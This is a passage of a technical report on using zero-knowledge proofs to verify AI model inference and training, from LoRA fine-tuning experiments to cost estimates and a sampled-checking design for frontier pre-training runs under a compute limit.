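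A floating-point training run is harder to repeat exactly than inference. In the backward pass, several threads can add to one total in whatever order they finish, a kind of addition that caused true randomness in Cankaya's tests. FlashAttention-3, a popular program for computing attention, does this in parts of its backward pass. Combining gradients from many chips can introduce more randomness. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya cites DeepSeek as evidence that developers of the largest models already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

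### What a proof about an unused copy tells a rival

If A serves a floating-point model but makes its proofs with an integer copy, B would learn what the copy does and would have to guess how far that applies to the original.

Proofs of individual answers would usually fail. With mismatches at 6.8% of positions, a 50-token reply would match completely only about 3% of the time if the mismatches were independent. Ticong reports a test in which none of 192 replies generated by conventional floating-point software matched the top choices of FlashProve's integer model at every position. A could instead generate a reply with the copy and prove that one, but B would then have a proof of an answer that no user received.

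FlashProve's looser optional setting could accept such replies, but Ticong points out that the result depends on the limits the verifier sets, and that passing doesn't show how the text was produced. The limits must also be wide enough for an honest reply to pass. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the original at 13.7% of positions, while the two 8-bit versions disagreed with the original at only 4.5% and 6.1%. A check loose enough to accept the original would therefore probably also accept an 8-bit version, and perhaps a lightly retrained model.

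Test scores are more useful, because an average can stay about the same despite many small differences. If the copy scores 82% on a knowledge test, the original probably scores a little higher. The copy is weaker evidence about rare behaviour. Even if it gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 questions, the original might still give one, especially when the two differ in something as visible as the style of their answers.

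B also needs evidence that the copy came from the deployed model. Solberg's proofs cover only the integer version, not the original weights. If the original weights are public, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the commitments. If they are secret, A could convert a safer or weaker model and produce valid proofs about it. To rule this out, A would also have to commit to the original weights and prove the conversion. B would still need evidence that the deployed model used those weights.

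An agreement could avoid most of these problems by defining A's model as the integer version. A would then have to commit to, evaluate and deploy the same integers, and A itself would bear the loss of quality.

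## Can training be proved as well as inference?

The tools that prove inference also work for training, but the experiments so far are much smaller. Researchers have proved single steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a specialised dataset) for language models with up to 13 billion weights. When every weight changes, as in training from scratch, the largest networks have had about ten million weights. One preprint claims a proof of a complete fine-tuning run but doesn't name the model.

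### What a training step adds

A proof of a training step includes a forward pass, like a proof of inference, and has to show four more things:

1. The batch comes from the dataset that A committed to, in the agreed order.
2. The gradients, the backward pass's measurements of how each weight affects the error, are correct.
3. The update follows the agreed optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights.
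4. The new weights match the commitment from which the next step starts.

To prove where the batch comes from, A first publishes the root of a hash tree with one leaf per training example. For each example in a batch, A proves that it knows the hashes linking that leaf to the root, which takes 18 levels for 200,000 examples. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes two ways to choose the examples. A public random seed can determine their positions, so that B can work out the same list, or A can keep the positions secret and prove only that the examples belong to the tree. Secrecy added 6.4% to the proving time in the preprint's tests, but it prevents outsiders from reconstructing the batches.

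A tiny network shows what the gradient check involves. It multiplies an input of 2 by the weights 1 and −1, which gives 2 and −2. ReLU turns these into 2 and 0. The network then triples the first number and adds the second, which gives an output of 6. The correct output is 5, so the error is 1.

The backward pass starts from this error. The gradient of each output weight is the error times the number that weight multiplied in the forward pass, which gives 2 and 0. To reach the first layer, the network multiplies the error by the output weights, which gives 3 and 1. The 3 stays the same, but the 1 becomes 0 because ReLU set that neuron to zero in the forward pass. Multiplying by the input of 2 gives gradients of 6 and 0 for the first two weights.

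Most of this work is matrix multiplication, so sumcheck can handle it. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, write out the equations for a network of fully connected layers. If A is a layer's input, W its weights, Z its output and G the gradient of the quantity in the subscript, each layer needs three products:

$$Z = AW, \qquad G_A = G_Z W^{\top}, \qquad G_W = A^{\top} G_Z .$$

A training step has about three times as many large matrix products as inference on the same data, because the backward pass adds about two for each one in the forward pass.

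In the non-linear steps, the backward pass must block the same neurons as the forward pass. In zkDL, the prover commits to the absolute value and the sign of every number that enters ReLU. In the tiny network, the absolute values are 2 and 2, and the signs are 1 and 0. Multiplying the absolute values by the signs gives the forward result, 2 and 0. Multiplying the incoming gradients, 3 and 1, by the same signs gives the backward result, 3 and 0. If the prover changed the second sign to 1 to let the blocked gradient through, the forward result would also be wrong. The verifier uses a random number to merge these equations into one.

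The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, multiplies each gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first two weights go from 1 and −1 to 0.94 and −1. The output weights change as well, and the network's output falls from 6 to about 5.6, closer to the correct 5.

Large models usually use a more complicated optimiser, AdamW. For every weight w with gradient g, it keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares:

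$$m' = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v' = \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w' = w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m'}{\sqrt{\hat v'}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w .$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero, and ε prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for the first steps, when the averages are still close to their starting value of zero. If the first gradient is 6, the corrected averages are 6 and 36, so the fraction is about 1 and the weight moves by about η. Proving the division and the square root requires lookups for every weight that changes.

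The commitment also has to include the two averages. If A could make up v at each step, it could replace the 36 with 0.0001, and the weight would move 600 times as far. A could then steer the model almost anywhere and still satisfy every equation.

AdamW also needs precise arithmetic. By default, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* keeps 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.00006. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate. The preprint gradually lowers that rate towards the end of a run, and once it falls below about 0.00003, most updates would round to zero.

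The proof of the update starts from the new weights and works backwards. With gradient descent, the verifier can split a claim about the new weights into separate claims about the old weights and the gradients, as it does for the additions inside a transformer. The prover then proves the claim about the gradients by working through the backward pass and then the forward pass.

### From the first weights to the last

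Let C₀ be A's commitment to the starting weights W₀ and the starting averages. C₁ is the commitment after one step, and so on up to C_T for the final weights W_T. The proof of step t, written π_t, shows that A knows a state that matches C_t and a batch from the committed dataset, and that one training step turns this state into one that matches C_{t+1}. The whole run is a chain:

$$C_0 \xrightarrow{\ \pi_0\ } C_1 \xrightarrow{\ \pi_1\ } C_2 \longrightarrow \cdots \xrightarrow{\ \pi_{T-1}\ } C_T .$$

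B checks each proof and confirms that it starts from the commitment where the previous one ended. If A secretly replaced the weights after step 500, the new weights would have a different commitment, and A would have no valid proof leading to it.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning*, each link in the chain is a hash of the previous link, the update, the learning rate and details such as the step number. This prevents A from leaving out or reordering steps. However, the preprint uses the same symbol for this link and for a plain hash of the weights, which are different values. B would need the link to check the history and the plain hash to compare the result with the deployed model.

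The preprint reports 220 kB of proof per step, so 10,000 steps would produce 2.2 GB. Recursion combines these proofs into one. Suppose a run has eight steps. A merges the first two proofs into a new one, which shows that A knows some C₁, a valid proof from C₀ to C₁ and a valid proof from C₁ to C₂. The new proof leads from C₀ to C₂, and C₁ becomes part of the witness. A does the same with the other pairs, which leaves four proofs, then two, then one that leads from C₀ to C₈. For 10,000 steps, this takes 14 rounds and 9,999 merges.

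The preprint reports that this merging took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds. Checking 10,000 separate proofs at 7.6 milliseconds each would have taken 76 seconds.

Recursion doesn't reduce A's main burden, because A still has to prove every step before merging the proofs. But A can prove many steps at the same time on different GPUs, whereas training has to run them in order because each step needs the weights from the one before. To prove a step, A needs the weights and averages from the start of that step. For a model with 13 billion weights, this is 39 billion numbers, or 156 GB at four bytes each. Storing them for 10,000 steps would take about 1.6 petabytes, although A could save fewer copies and recompute the steps in between. The same chain would also let B ask for proofs of only some steps, which matters more for frontier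 runs.

### Experiments before 2025

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in their 2023 paper, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. Their proof covered a whole training run, but of logistic regression, a simple method that amounts to a single layer of weights. According to Liang and colleagues, the model had about a thousand weights, the proof took ten minutes, and the commitments took another hour. Liang and colleagues write in one place that they re-ran the code on their own hardware to get these times, but in another that they took them from the original paper.

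The zkDL system followed the same year, with a network of eight hidden layers and about ten million weights that classified small photographs. Sun and colleagues compared three ways to prove a training step on 64 images. Proving the layers one by one took 49 seconds. Proving similar operations from different layers together cut this to 6.2 seconds. Proving 1,024 steps together took about 15 minutes, or 0.86 seconds per step.

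This method, called stacking, differs from recursion. The zkDL prover commits to the numbers that pass between layers, so it doesn't have to prove the layers in order. It can stack the matrix products from many steps and prove them all with a single sumcheck that is only a few rounds longer. The average proving time stops improving at 16 steps, because the data no longer fit in the GPU's memory, but proof size and checking time keep falling. Checking is still slow. A single step took 6.3 seconds to check, slightly longer than to prove.

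*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which focused on combining the proofs of many training steps. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one step of training VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, and the proof took 0.13 seconds to check. At that rate, proving a hundred steps would take about a day.

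Some systems prove a property of the training method, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. The trainer caps each example's gradient and adds random noise, and the proof shows that it did both. Confidential-DPproof, from 2024, took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and the auditor had to stay online throughout. According to Xia and colleagues, VeriDP handles models with up to 11.2 million weights and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core.

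### Why changing few weights costs less

Most proofs of training on language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model. The developer freezes the original weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. In a model with 13 billion weights, W might have 5,120 rows and columns, or 26 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 82,000 weights. Adding such a pair to one matrix in each of 40 layers gives 3.3 million trainable weights, about one for every 4,000 in the original model.

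With LoRA, the frozen weights need only one commitment for the whole run. In full training with AdamW, every step changes all 13 billion weights and both of their averages, so A has to commit to 39 billion new numbers and prove that it rounded each one correctly. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured, the commitments would take 80 to 92 minutes per step, compared with less than two seconds for LoRA. At FlashProve's speed, the commitments for full training would still take nearly four minutes per step.

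A prover can also skip the gradients of the frozen weights, which removes about one of the three matrix products per layer. The rest of the step stays the same size, because the forward pass still runs through the whole model and the backward pass must still carry the error down to the lowest layer with trainable weights.

This advantage shrinks as the batch grows, because updating the weights takes the same amount of work whether a step covers one example or thousands. For a 13-billion-weight model and a batch of a million tokens, proving the forward pass alone would take about 6,500 seconds at Sable's best speed, so four minutes for new commitments is minor. Fine-tuning would still be much easier to prove than full training, but mainly because it uses far fewer tokens.

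### Fine-tuning experiments

Tests of VeriLoRA have used the largest models so far. Liao, Wang and colleagues introduced the system in *zkLoRA* (2025), under that earlier name. It proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of a LoRA step. The backward pass needs new lookups, such as one for the derivative of the activation function, and a separate protocol shows that the prover transposed a matrix correctly.

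On one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, proving one training step took between 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Each step used a single training example, and LoRA changed only one of the matrices in each attention layer.

VeriLoRA leaves out several parts of an ordinary training run. It uses plain gradient descent, so it avoids AdamW's moving averages, divisions and square roots. Its proofs cover the computation on a batch but not how the batch was chosen. It produces a separate set of proofs for every step and doesn't merge them.

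One of the published equations also omits part of the gradient. Because of the additions in a transformer, the error should flow back along two paths, directly through each addition and through the weight matrices. The paper's formula for the second half of a layer includes only the second path, though the software may include both. Gradient mistakes are easy to overlook because they might only make a model learn a little worse, whereas a wrong forward pass usually ruins its answers. A proof of the wrong equations would still pass, so B would have to review the backward equations as carefully as the forward ones.

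Xia and colleagues found that, in LoRA proofs, opening the commitments to the frozen weights took nearly the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on intermediate values grew with input length. Longer examples therefore take less proving time per token. One configuration with 13 billion weights ran out of memory on a 40 GB GPU but finished on an 80 GB one. Taotao Wang is an author of both this paper and VeriLoRA, so this isn't an independent test of VeriLoRA.

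*Verifiable Fine-Tuning* (October 2025) describes the most complete design. It covers the dataset, AdamW, the chain and recursion, and reports 16.8 seconds per step when the thin matrices have 8 rows or columns and 31.2 seconds when they have 16. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts new text, was 2 to 3% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Tampering with the learning rate made the proofs fail, as intended.

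These timings are hard to accept without independent confirmation. The preprint doesn't identify the base model or give its size. It describes a pass over the data as 10,000 steps, but 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make only 3,125 steps. A batch of that size would contain up to 131,000 tokens. Proving it in 16.8 seconds on four GPUs would mean about 1,950 tokens per second per GPU, 18 times FlashProve's speed, even though FlashProve proves only the forward pass. Either the base model is very small or each proof covers much less than a full batch. For now, the preprint is more useful as a design than as evidence of how much computation the proofs need.

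| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Whole run of logistic regression | about 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| zkDL (2023) | One step on 64 images | 10 million | 6.2 s, or 0.86 s on average in a stack of 1,024 | 282 kB, or 9 kB on average, with commitments | 6.3 s, or 0.19 s on average |
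| ZkAudit (2024) | One step on one image | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | One step | 10.1 million | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | LoRA steps, merged into one proof | not named | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step | 4.1 MB for the run | 0.18 s for the run |
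| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One forward pass on 512 tokens, no training step | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s, plus 138 to 206 s once for commitments | 17 to 20 MiB | under 0.5 s |

### The cost of a modest run

Suppose State A fine-tunes a model with 13 billion weights on 10,000 examples, one at a time, as in the VeriLoRA tests. At 249 seconds per step, the proofs take

$$10{,}000 \times 249\ \text{s} \approx 2.5\ \text{million seconds},$$

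or about 29 days on one GPU. The training itself would take around 40 minutes, going by Xia and colleagues' thousandfold overhead.

The commitments could more than triple this. Liao and colleagues write that the 554 seconds are spent committing to intermediate results, which change at every step. If A had to repeat all of that work 10,000 times, the total would rise to 93 days. But the part that covers the frozen weights has to be done only once, so the true figure is between 29 and 93 days. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg assumed for a newer chip, this would cost $1,700 to $5,600. With a hundred GPUs, A could finish in 7 to 22 hours.

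A proof of training would be harder for B to check than a proof of inference. Without recursion, B would need about ten hours to check the proofs, and if every step uses new commitments, B would have to download 2.3 terabytes of them. The estimate also leaves out the proof that the examples belong to the committed dataset and the more complicated arithmetic of AdamW.

Newer techniques could make training proofs much faster. VeriLoRA uses 254-bit numbers and elliptic curves, much like zkLLM. If training proofs sped up as much as inference proofs have, 93 days would shrink to about two. The gain might be smaller, because training needs more precise numbers than the 8-bit ones that make Sable fast.

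### Proving the result instead of the run

All these proofs take more computation as the number of training steps grows. Liang and colleagues avoid this in zkLLMPoT, their protocol for proving test scores. Although the name stands for a "proof of training", the protocol proves only a single forward pass of the finished model on the auditor's text. It leaves out the training data, the backward pass and the optimiser, so the computation needed doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

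The proof shows the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the auditor's text, which can be evidence of what the training achieved. In one published case that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. If A claimed to have specialised a model in this way, B could test the claim, and the proof could also compare the model with an earlier one that A had committed to. But B couldn't tell which data or how much computing A had used, since different training runs can reach the same loss.

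The proving times are partly estimates. Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately, on artificial numbers in matrices of the right size, and added up the times. This gave 41 to 59 seconds for the four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. For their 13-billion-weight model, they measured the matrix products but interpolated the times for non-linear steps from smaller tests, and estimated the time to prepare the openings by fitting a curve. Softmax, a non-linear step, takes 56 to 64% of the proving time in the smaller models, so most of the 131 seconds they give for the largest model is probably interpolated.

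Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for 13 billion, but is done only once per model. Liang and colleagues point out that their models are about a hundred times as large as those in earlier proofs of training, and that proving a forward pass takes less time than proving a single training step did in the earlier systems. Because a forward pass is only part of a training step, this is not evidence that training has become faster to prove.

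## What would it take to prove a frontier training run?

Nobody has proved a training run anywhere near frontier size, and proving every operation in one would cost far more than the training itself. The most detailed proposal so far avoids this by having the developer record the whole run and prove only small parts that the verifier picks at random. Its designers expect this to add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, but they have not built it.

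### Three prices for a $100 million run

Suppose State A spends $100 million to train a dense model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The first two prices below come from simple multiplication, and the third is the designers' estimate.

| What A proves | Arithmetic | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation, at an overhead estimated in 2025 | $100 million × 500,000 | $50 trillion |
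| Every operation, if the overhead measured for inference carried over to training | $100 million × 41 to 94 | $4.1 to 9.4 billion |
| Random samples of a recorded run | 2 to 10% of $100 million | $2 to 10 million |

The factor of 500,000 is an estimate by Baker and colleagues. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite it in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, the June 2026 preprint that contains the sampled design. At that overhead, the proof would cost more than the United States economy produces in a year. The preprint also quotes *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs, in which Yonadav Shavit wrote that such proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues called proving every backward pass of a large language model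 impractical with current techniques.

The second price assumes that training can be proved with about the same overhead as inference, which nobody has shown. Proofs of inference take 41 to 94 times as long as the plain computation, but Xia and colleagues put the ratio at about a thousand for fine-tuning steps. At that ratio, the proof would cost $100 billion.

Still, a few billion dollars is not an absurd guess. The Llama run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15.6 trillion tokens at six operations per weight per token. At its best speed, Solberg's prover, Sable, would prove the forward passes alone for about $2 billion. A training step has about three times as many large matrix products as a forward pass, so the total would be around $6 billion. But Sable works with 8-bit whole numbers, and according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier developer does all of its pre-training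 in that format.

The third price is so much lower because A would prove only a tiny fraction of the operations. This gives B a weaker guarantee. B would almost certainly catch large-scale cheating but could easily miss small-scale cheating.

### Recording the run

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Before the run, A publishes one hash that fixes the training data, the starting weights and a specification of a single training step. The specification lists every operation and its size, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the optimiser, the seed used to shuffle the data, and the messages the servers exchange.

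A keeps the specification secret, which proofs of training don't normally allow. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the training process is often a trade secret, yet the public proof or the program that checks it contains a description of that process. Baker and colleagues also saw the loss of secrecy about a model's architecture as a drawback of such proofs. In the new design, the public checking program is the same for every model and reads A's specification as part of the witness. B could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

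At every step of the run, A's GPUs build hash trees for six blocks of numbers in each layer: its input and output, the three matrices that go into attention, and the result of attention. For 2,048 tokens, these blocks total about 275 MB per layer, or 35 GB for the whole model. Each step's roots are added to a hash chain.

So far, all of these hashes come from A, which could make up a consistent record of a run that never happened. The design therefore adds a device that A doesn't control, which hashes the traffic on the cables between the servers. Ideally this device is a passive tap that B owns. A programmable network card that signs its own reports could be in place sooner, but a state could subvert it more easily.

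The two records use different hash functions. The GPUs use Poseidon, which is slow on ordinary chips but needs only about 1,500 equations to prove each path through a hash tree. The taps use SHA-256, which is fast enough for network hardware but needs about 150,000.

### Challenging a step

B chooses a random seed before training starts and gives A only a commitment to it. When A has finished its record, B signs the last link so that A can no longer change the chain, and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers A has to prove. If A had known the seed earlier, it could have cheated on the parts it would not have to prove.

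A reruns each selected step on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves a program ran correctly. Here the program is the public checker. It confirms that A's numbers match the recorded hashes and that a random selection of operations is correct, but it doesn't repeat the training.

The small matrix product from the section on single answers shows how this works. One server multiplies M by W and sends the result to the next server. B asks A to prove the top right entry, which is 22. A builds the proof from the row (1, 2), the column (6, 8) and the 22, each with its path to a recorded root. The proof shows that 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 and that the same 22 appears at the right place in the message the tap recorded, without revealing any of these numbers to B.

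In a real run the numbers are floating-point, so the proof also has to check how the chip rounded. If a chip keeps four significant digits and adds 1,234 and 5.678, the exact sum is 1,239.678 and the chip stores 1,240. Working in thousandths, the proof checks that 1,234,000 + 5,678 = 1,239,678 and that the stored 1,240,000 is within 500 of that sum, which is half the gap between neighbouring four-digit numbers. The real circuits do the same with the binary digits of the GPU's formats, using about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. For activation functions, a table of all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs is enough.

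Each output number in one of Llama's matrix multiplications is a sum of 16,384 products, so checking one takes about 1.5 million equations. For 2,048 tokens, the output matrix has 33.5 million numbers, and checking them all would take about 5 × 10¹³ equations, twice as many as the design allows for a whole training step. Sumcheck would take far less computation, but it can't handle rounding. The proof therefore checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each output matrix.

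Fast GPU programs never write attention scores to main memory, so A can't commit to them. Checking a single attention output then means recomputing attention over the whole text. To limit the work, the design checks only 500 of these outputs per layer.

The first proof, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the genesis proof, comes at the very start. B picks random examples from the committed data, and A trains on them for one step from the committed starting weights and proves that step. Because B chooses the examples after A has published its commitments, A can't prepare the step in advance. After that, B can issue challenges of several sizes:

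| Challenge | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Price | Number in the suggested mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The mix would cost about $326,000 over a run of 100,000 steps, or 0.33% of the training budget. Proving every step in full, even with random checks inside each step, would cost $1.4 billion.

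These prices assume a speed of a million equations per second per GPU, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. They also estimate that each multiplication and addition takes 50 to 150 equations.

### What random checks catch, and what they miss

If a fraction f of the numbers is wrong and B checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong number is

$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

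In the small example, suppose A changes the 50 to 51, so that one number in four is wrong. One check finds it a quarter of the time, and ten checks, each drawn afresh from the four, find it 94% of the time. For f = 1% and k = 4,605, the chance of a miss is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. Rarer faults are much harder to find:

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 99% chance of success |
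|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10⁻²⁰ | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 63% | about 46,000 |
| One number in 33.5 million | 99.99% | nearly all 33.5 million |

Among rare faults, one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many checks to catch. Attention gets less protection still, because 500 checks would miss a 1% fault about 0.7% of the time and a 0.1% fault 61% of the time. Sumcheck avoids this weakness because it combines all the numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that an approximate version of sumcheck could eventually replace the sampling and cut the largest part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100.

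The same formula applies to whole steps. If 1% of a run's 100,000 steps are false and B checks 1,000 of them, the probability that B misses every false step is 0.00004. If only one step is false, B has a 1% chance of checking it.

One false step could be enough for A. For example, A could swap in the weights of a model it had trained elsewhere at step 60,000, then continue honestly. Every later step would be valid, and the taps would record nothing unusual. B could make this harder by also comparing a few thousand random weights before and after every step, because AdamW rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate. A would then have to spread the change over many steps, which would make B more likely to catch it.

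B could also pay for more checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen full steps would cost $7 to 14 million. Their headline estimate instead uses the $326,000 mix, which includes only ten full steps. Checking the larger sample would at least double the total cost in most cases.

### Keeping a run under a compute limit

The design could enforce a limit on computing while the run is still going. A includes the limit in its first commitment, and each step proof updates a public counter:

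$$F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}.$$

Here F_step is the number of operations in one step, which the proof computes from the secret specification. The Llama run would use about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations per step if it had 100,000 steps. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, A could prove 26,315 steps. The next step would take the counter past the limit, so no valid proof of that step could exist. Checking the counter takes one addition and one comparison per proof.

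A could keep training at that point, because nothing in the design switches off its chips. But it would fail B's next challenge, so B would find out during the run instead of after the model was finished. The delay would depend on how often B issued challenges and checked the tap records.

The counter relies on the specification, so A would have to cheat by doing more work than it declared:

- If A trains a wider model than it declared, its weight matrices have a different shape. The paths through the hash tree of starting weights won't match, and one opening in the genesis proof exposes this.
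- If A adds layers, the recorded chain ends too early and the gradients at the last declared layer are wrong. The traffic between servers also increases.
- If A trains on extra data, some steps use examples that are not in the committed dataset.
- If A runs extra steps, the taps count more rounds of messages than A's record contains.

For extra data, suppose A trains on α times as much as it declared and B checks the inputs at Q random points. B's chance of catching A is

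$$1-\alpha^{-Q}.$$

Two checks will, 99% of the time, catch a training run that uses ten times its compute limit. Reaching the same detection rate takes seven checks for a run that uses twice the limit and 49 for one that exceeds it by 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

A compute limit is easier to check than most rules because a small breach does little harm. An extra 0.1% of data would probably escape these checks, but it would hardly change the total computation. The same extra data could matter a great deal under a rule about what the data may contain, since A might use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model. The design also allows A to make other promises in advance, such as that a public classifier will flag less than a certain share of the training data, but B would need many more random checks to enforce a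 promise like that.

All of this applies only to the servers that B's taps can see, and not to any chips that A never declared.

### What the estimate leaves out

Most of the $2 to 10 million would pay for repeatability. A can answer a challenge only if its GPUs reproduce the original step bit for bit, which requires slower versions of some programs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs. Each step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Their estimate applies these percentages to a model 58 times as large, which would train on thousands of GPUs.

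The slowdown grows with sequence length because it comes mainly from the backward pass of attention, so a run on longer sequences could exceed the estimate. Large runs also tend to split individual matrix products among the eight GPUs of a server, and the repeatable ways of combining the partial results reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89%. The preprint suggests in one place that this could add 6 to 10% to the time for each step, and in another that the effect is probably small because the GPUs can compute while they exchange data. The $2 to 10 million estimate doesn't include any such added time.

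Building the hash trees during training accounts for another 0.5 to 1.5%, assuming a better program than the team's current one, which slowed training by 1.6 to 3.3%.

The storage estimate doesn't fit the security analysis. It assumes that A keeps the weights from only the last 100 steps. One copy is 810 GB, so 100 copies take 81 TB and cost about $50,000 a year to store. But if B reveals its seed only after the last step, the seed can select any step in the run, and A will already have deleted the weights from most of them. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes and, at the same rate, cost $50 million a year. Storing AdamW's running averages would add to that.

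A could instead save a copy every 100 steps and recompute the rest. But if B chose 1,000 steps at random, A would have to repeat about 37% of the training to reach them all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a better solution, in which B commits to a separate seed for each stretch of steps and reveals it as soon as that stretch ends, so A only needs to keep the steps that B picks. Their security analysis doesn't yet cover this version.

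The estimate for a "full step" also appears to cover only a small part of one, because it uses 2,048 tokens. If the Llama run had 100,000 steps, each would contain about 156 million tokens, or 76,000 pieces of that size. B could choose one piece at random from each step, but would then be very unlikely to find a single false piece. Checking a weight's gradient for the whole step would require adding up the contributions from all 156 million tokens.

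Honest developers would sometimes fail the checks too, because GPUs occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If each fault affected a different step, 0.1 to 1% of steps would contain one. The fault won't recur when A reruns the step, so the results won't match the recorded hashes and A can't answer the challenge. If B checked 1,000 random steps, an honest A would fail one to ten of them on average.

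The design has B reject the run if A can't open a selected step. In practice B would have to tolerate a few failures, and a dishonest A could pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems, including how to tell the two apart.

### How far the design is from working

The backward pass is the riskiest of the thirteen problems. In 2023, Sun and colleagues used zkDL to produce a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, for a model with more than a million weights. The later Kaizen and VeriLoRA systems also passed that size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention Sun and colleagues' work in their preprint, but write in one place that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million weights or more, which is wrong as stated.

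Later in the preprint, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a narrower, more defensible claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Those earlier systems all convert the computation to whole numbers first. The team aims to prove backpropagation for a transformer with at least a million weights, with gradients that match the GPU's to the last bit. They say that a fundamental obstacle to this would force them to redesign the protocol.

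Two other problems are on the critical path. One is building a repeatable backward pass for attention that adds less than 5% to the running time at 8,192 tokens or more. Current repeatable versions take 23 to 82% longer than the normal ones. The other is matching the traffic on the cables to the numbers in A's record. Nvidia's communication software has no fixed public format for this traffic, and the layout changes with its settings. The preferred kind of tap doesn't exist yet either. It would need an open design that B can inspect, and it would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second.

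Even a complete version of the design would leave out much of how developers train frontier models today:

- In mixture-of-experts models, which include DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the model decides during the run which experts handle each token. A would have to record these choices and prove them, and the traffic between servers would depend on them.
- In reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to improve a model's reasoning, the model trains on its own answers. A would have to prove how it produced the answers and how it scored them. If another model did the scoring, that model would need its own training record.
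- In runs that span several data centres, different parties may control different parts of the network, so B couldn't watch every link.
- Inside a server, the GPUs exchange data over links that the taps can't see.

The gap for reinforcement learning weakens the compute limit in particular. A developer could finish pre-training under the limit, with valid proofs, and then use any amount of uncounted compute for reinforcement learning.

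Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by about mid-2029, if there is coordinated progress on the open problems. They estimate that the alternative, special chips with built-in verification, would take six to ten years.

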